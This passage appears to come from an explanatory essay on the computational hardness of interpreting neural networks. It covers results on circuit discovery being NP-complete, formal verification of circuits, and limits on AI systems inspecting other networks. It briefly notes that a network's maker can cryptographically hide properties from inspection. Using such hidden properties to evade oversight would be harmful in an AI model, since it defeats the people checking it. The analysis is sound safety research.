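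It is also hard to tell whether something has no short description or people just haven't found one. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them all. There is no general method for proving that a particular long string is incompressible. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that useful short descriptions of trained networks may turn up one day. They suggest a good test, which is whether people can use such a description to write a capable network without training it. By this test, GPT-6 Astra had a good enough description for Breakout but not for handwritten digits.

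The reader also affects how short a description has to be. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers couldn't readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks made no sense to people. A language model that can take in 200,000 weights could read two such networks at once, but it may not understand them either. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that superhuman AI might understand networks that people never could. They don't argue for this in detail, but a much larger working memory would be one reason to expect it.

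For now, they recommend studying how networks learn instead of what the networks have learned. This is sensible advice for building better networks, but it helps less with the problem Salib's AI faces, because you can't tell from a training procedure which goals a network has learned.

### Which questions about circuits are hard

A network may have a short explanation that takes far too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem mathematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They considered plain networks of neurons in layers, which also make up a large part of a language model. Their basic question was whether such a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network.

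One way to find a circuit in a network is to test every possible set of neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, so checking them all at a billion tests per second would take over 8 million years.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for a single input, the question is NP-complete. This means that it is easy to check a proposed circuit, but that no efficient method can find one in every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. A method counts as efficient, and a question as tractable, if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Here are their results for several questions:

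| What the interpreter wants to find | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| A small set of neurons that carries a behaviour from one run into another | Intractable | Intractable |
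| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | Intractable, unless the chosen set is small | Intractable in general |
| A circuit of any size that works, and one neuron it cannot work without | Tractable | Unknown |

A sixth problem is also tractable: finding the neurons that activate strongly on every example of a concept and on none of a set of other examples. This is similar to naming, which AI interpreters already do well.

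The first question gets harder when it covers all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. The interpreter would have to show that the circuit and the network agree on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits match the network on test data but fail elsewhere.

The first three questions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. For these questions, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, methods that get as close to the smallest as one likes by using more computation, and three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. The questions also remain hard when the network is shallow.

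An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), proves that basic searches for circuits can be infeasible even when people can observe and alter every part of a network. Many scientists had hoped that such access would make artificial networks easy to study. The result supports the argument that access to the weights isn't enough to understand a network.

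### Settling for an easier question

The tractable circuit question in the table can be solved by binary search. The interpreter lists the neurons in any order and imagines removing them one by one. The circuit works with all the neurons present and fails with none, so there must be a neuron whose removal takes it from working to failing. The interpreter can find one by testing the circuit with the first half of the list removed, then testing the middle of whichever half contains such a change, and so on. This takes about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million.

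The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how misleading this can be. The network has six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines the parts with XOR, under which two equal signals cancel out. The first part passes on *x*₂. The second and third both pass on *x*₁, so they cancel out. The other three also cancel out, so the network's output is *x*₂.

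The circuit made up of the first three parts gives the right output because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing either copy leaves the other uncancelled, and the circuit fails. An interpreter who removed one part at a time would conclude that all three were essential. But removing both copies together leaves the first part, which gives the right output by itself.

Ensuring that no single part can be removed takes up to about *n*² tests for a network with *n* parts, or a million for 1,000 parts. Finding the smallest circuit can take far longer. An AI that runs tests quickly could do a million of them, but it would still get a circuit like the one with two useless copies of *x*₁.

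Hadad and colleagues also prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. In their experiments on image networks, circuits that earlier methods found from samples stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input. The guarantee for the new circuits covers only inputs near the chosen ones, and the image networks were standard test cases for verifiers rather than frontier models.

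### Worst cases and trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues' worst-case results show that no efficient method can answer a particular question for every possible network. Such proofs generally translate a well-known hard problem into a network so that finding the circuit would also solve the problem, and training may never produce a network like that.

Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. The best known is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Engineers checking chip designs routinely use software to solve SAT problems with millions of variables, because those problems have structure that makes them easier to solve. Since the first three questions in the table are NP-complete for a single input, an interpreter could translate them into SAT and use the same software. This shortcut probably isn't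 available for the first question when it covers all inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure too, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing methods often disagree and find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. This evidence isn't very strong, because poor methods would give poor results even on easy networks. Developers can also make the structure more helpful, as OpenAI did with its sparse models.

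Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions in their field, a network's maker can hide properties in it that no efficient inspection can detect.

These limits apply equally to people and AI systems because they concern how many steps a task takes. Greater intelligence doesn't exempt an AI from them, and neither does running many copies of it, since ten thousand copies can finish the work at most ten thousand times faster. In the search for small circuits among 1,000 neurons, a million times as much computing power would let the AI look for circuits of about 13 neurons instead of 10 in the same time.

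A million times as much computing power makes far more difference to a tractable question than to an intractable one. If the time needed to answer a question grows with the square of the network's size, the AI could handle a network 1,000 times as large. A superhuman AI might also notice structure that people have missed, which would make some apparently hard cases easy. And it might see that it doesn't need the smallest circuit, since one twice that size could be just as useful.

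Some questions are between these extremes. Suppose an AI is checking whether another network would still refuse a dangerous request if any combination of 30 chosen neurons failed. Trying every combination takes about a billion runs, however many other neurons the network has. With a thousand times as much computing power, the AI could check 40 neurons. If a network at the AI's own level had 60 such neurons, checking them would take a billion times as many runs as checking 30.
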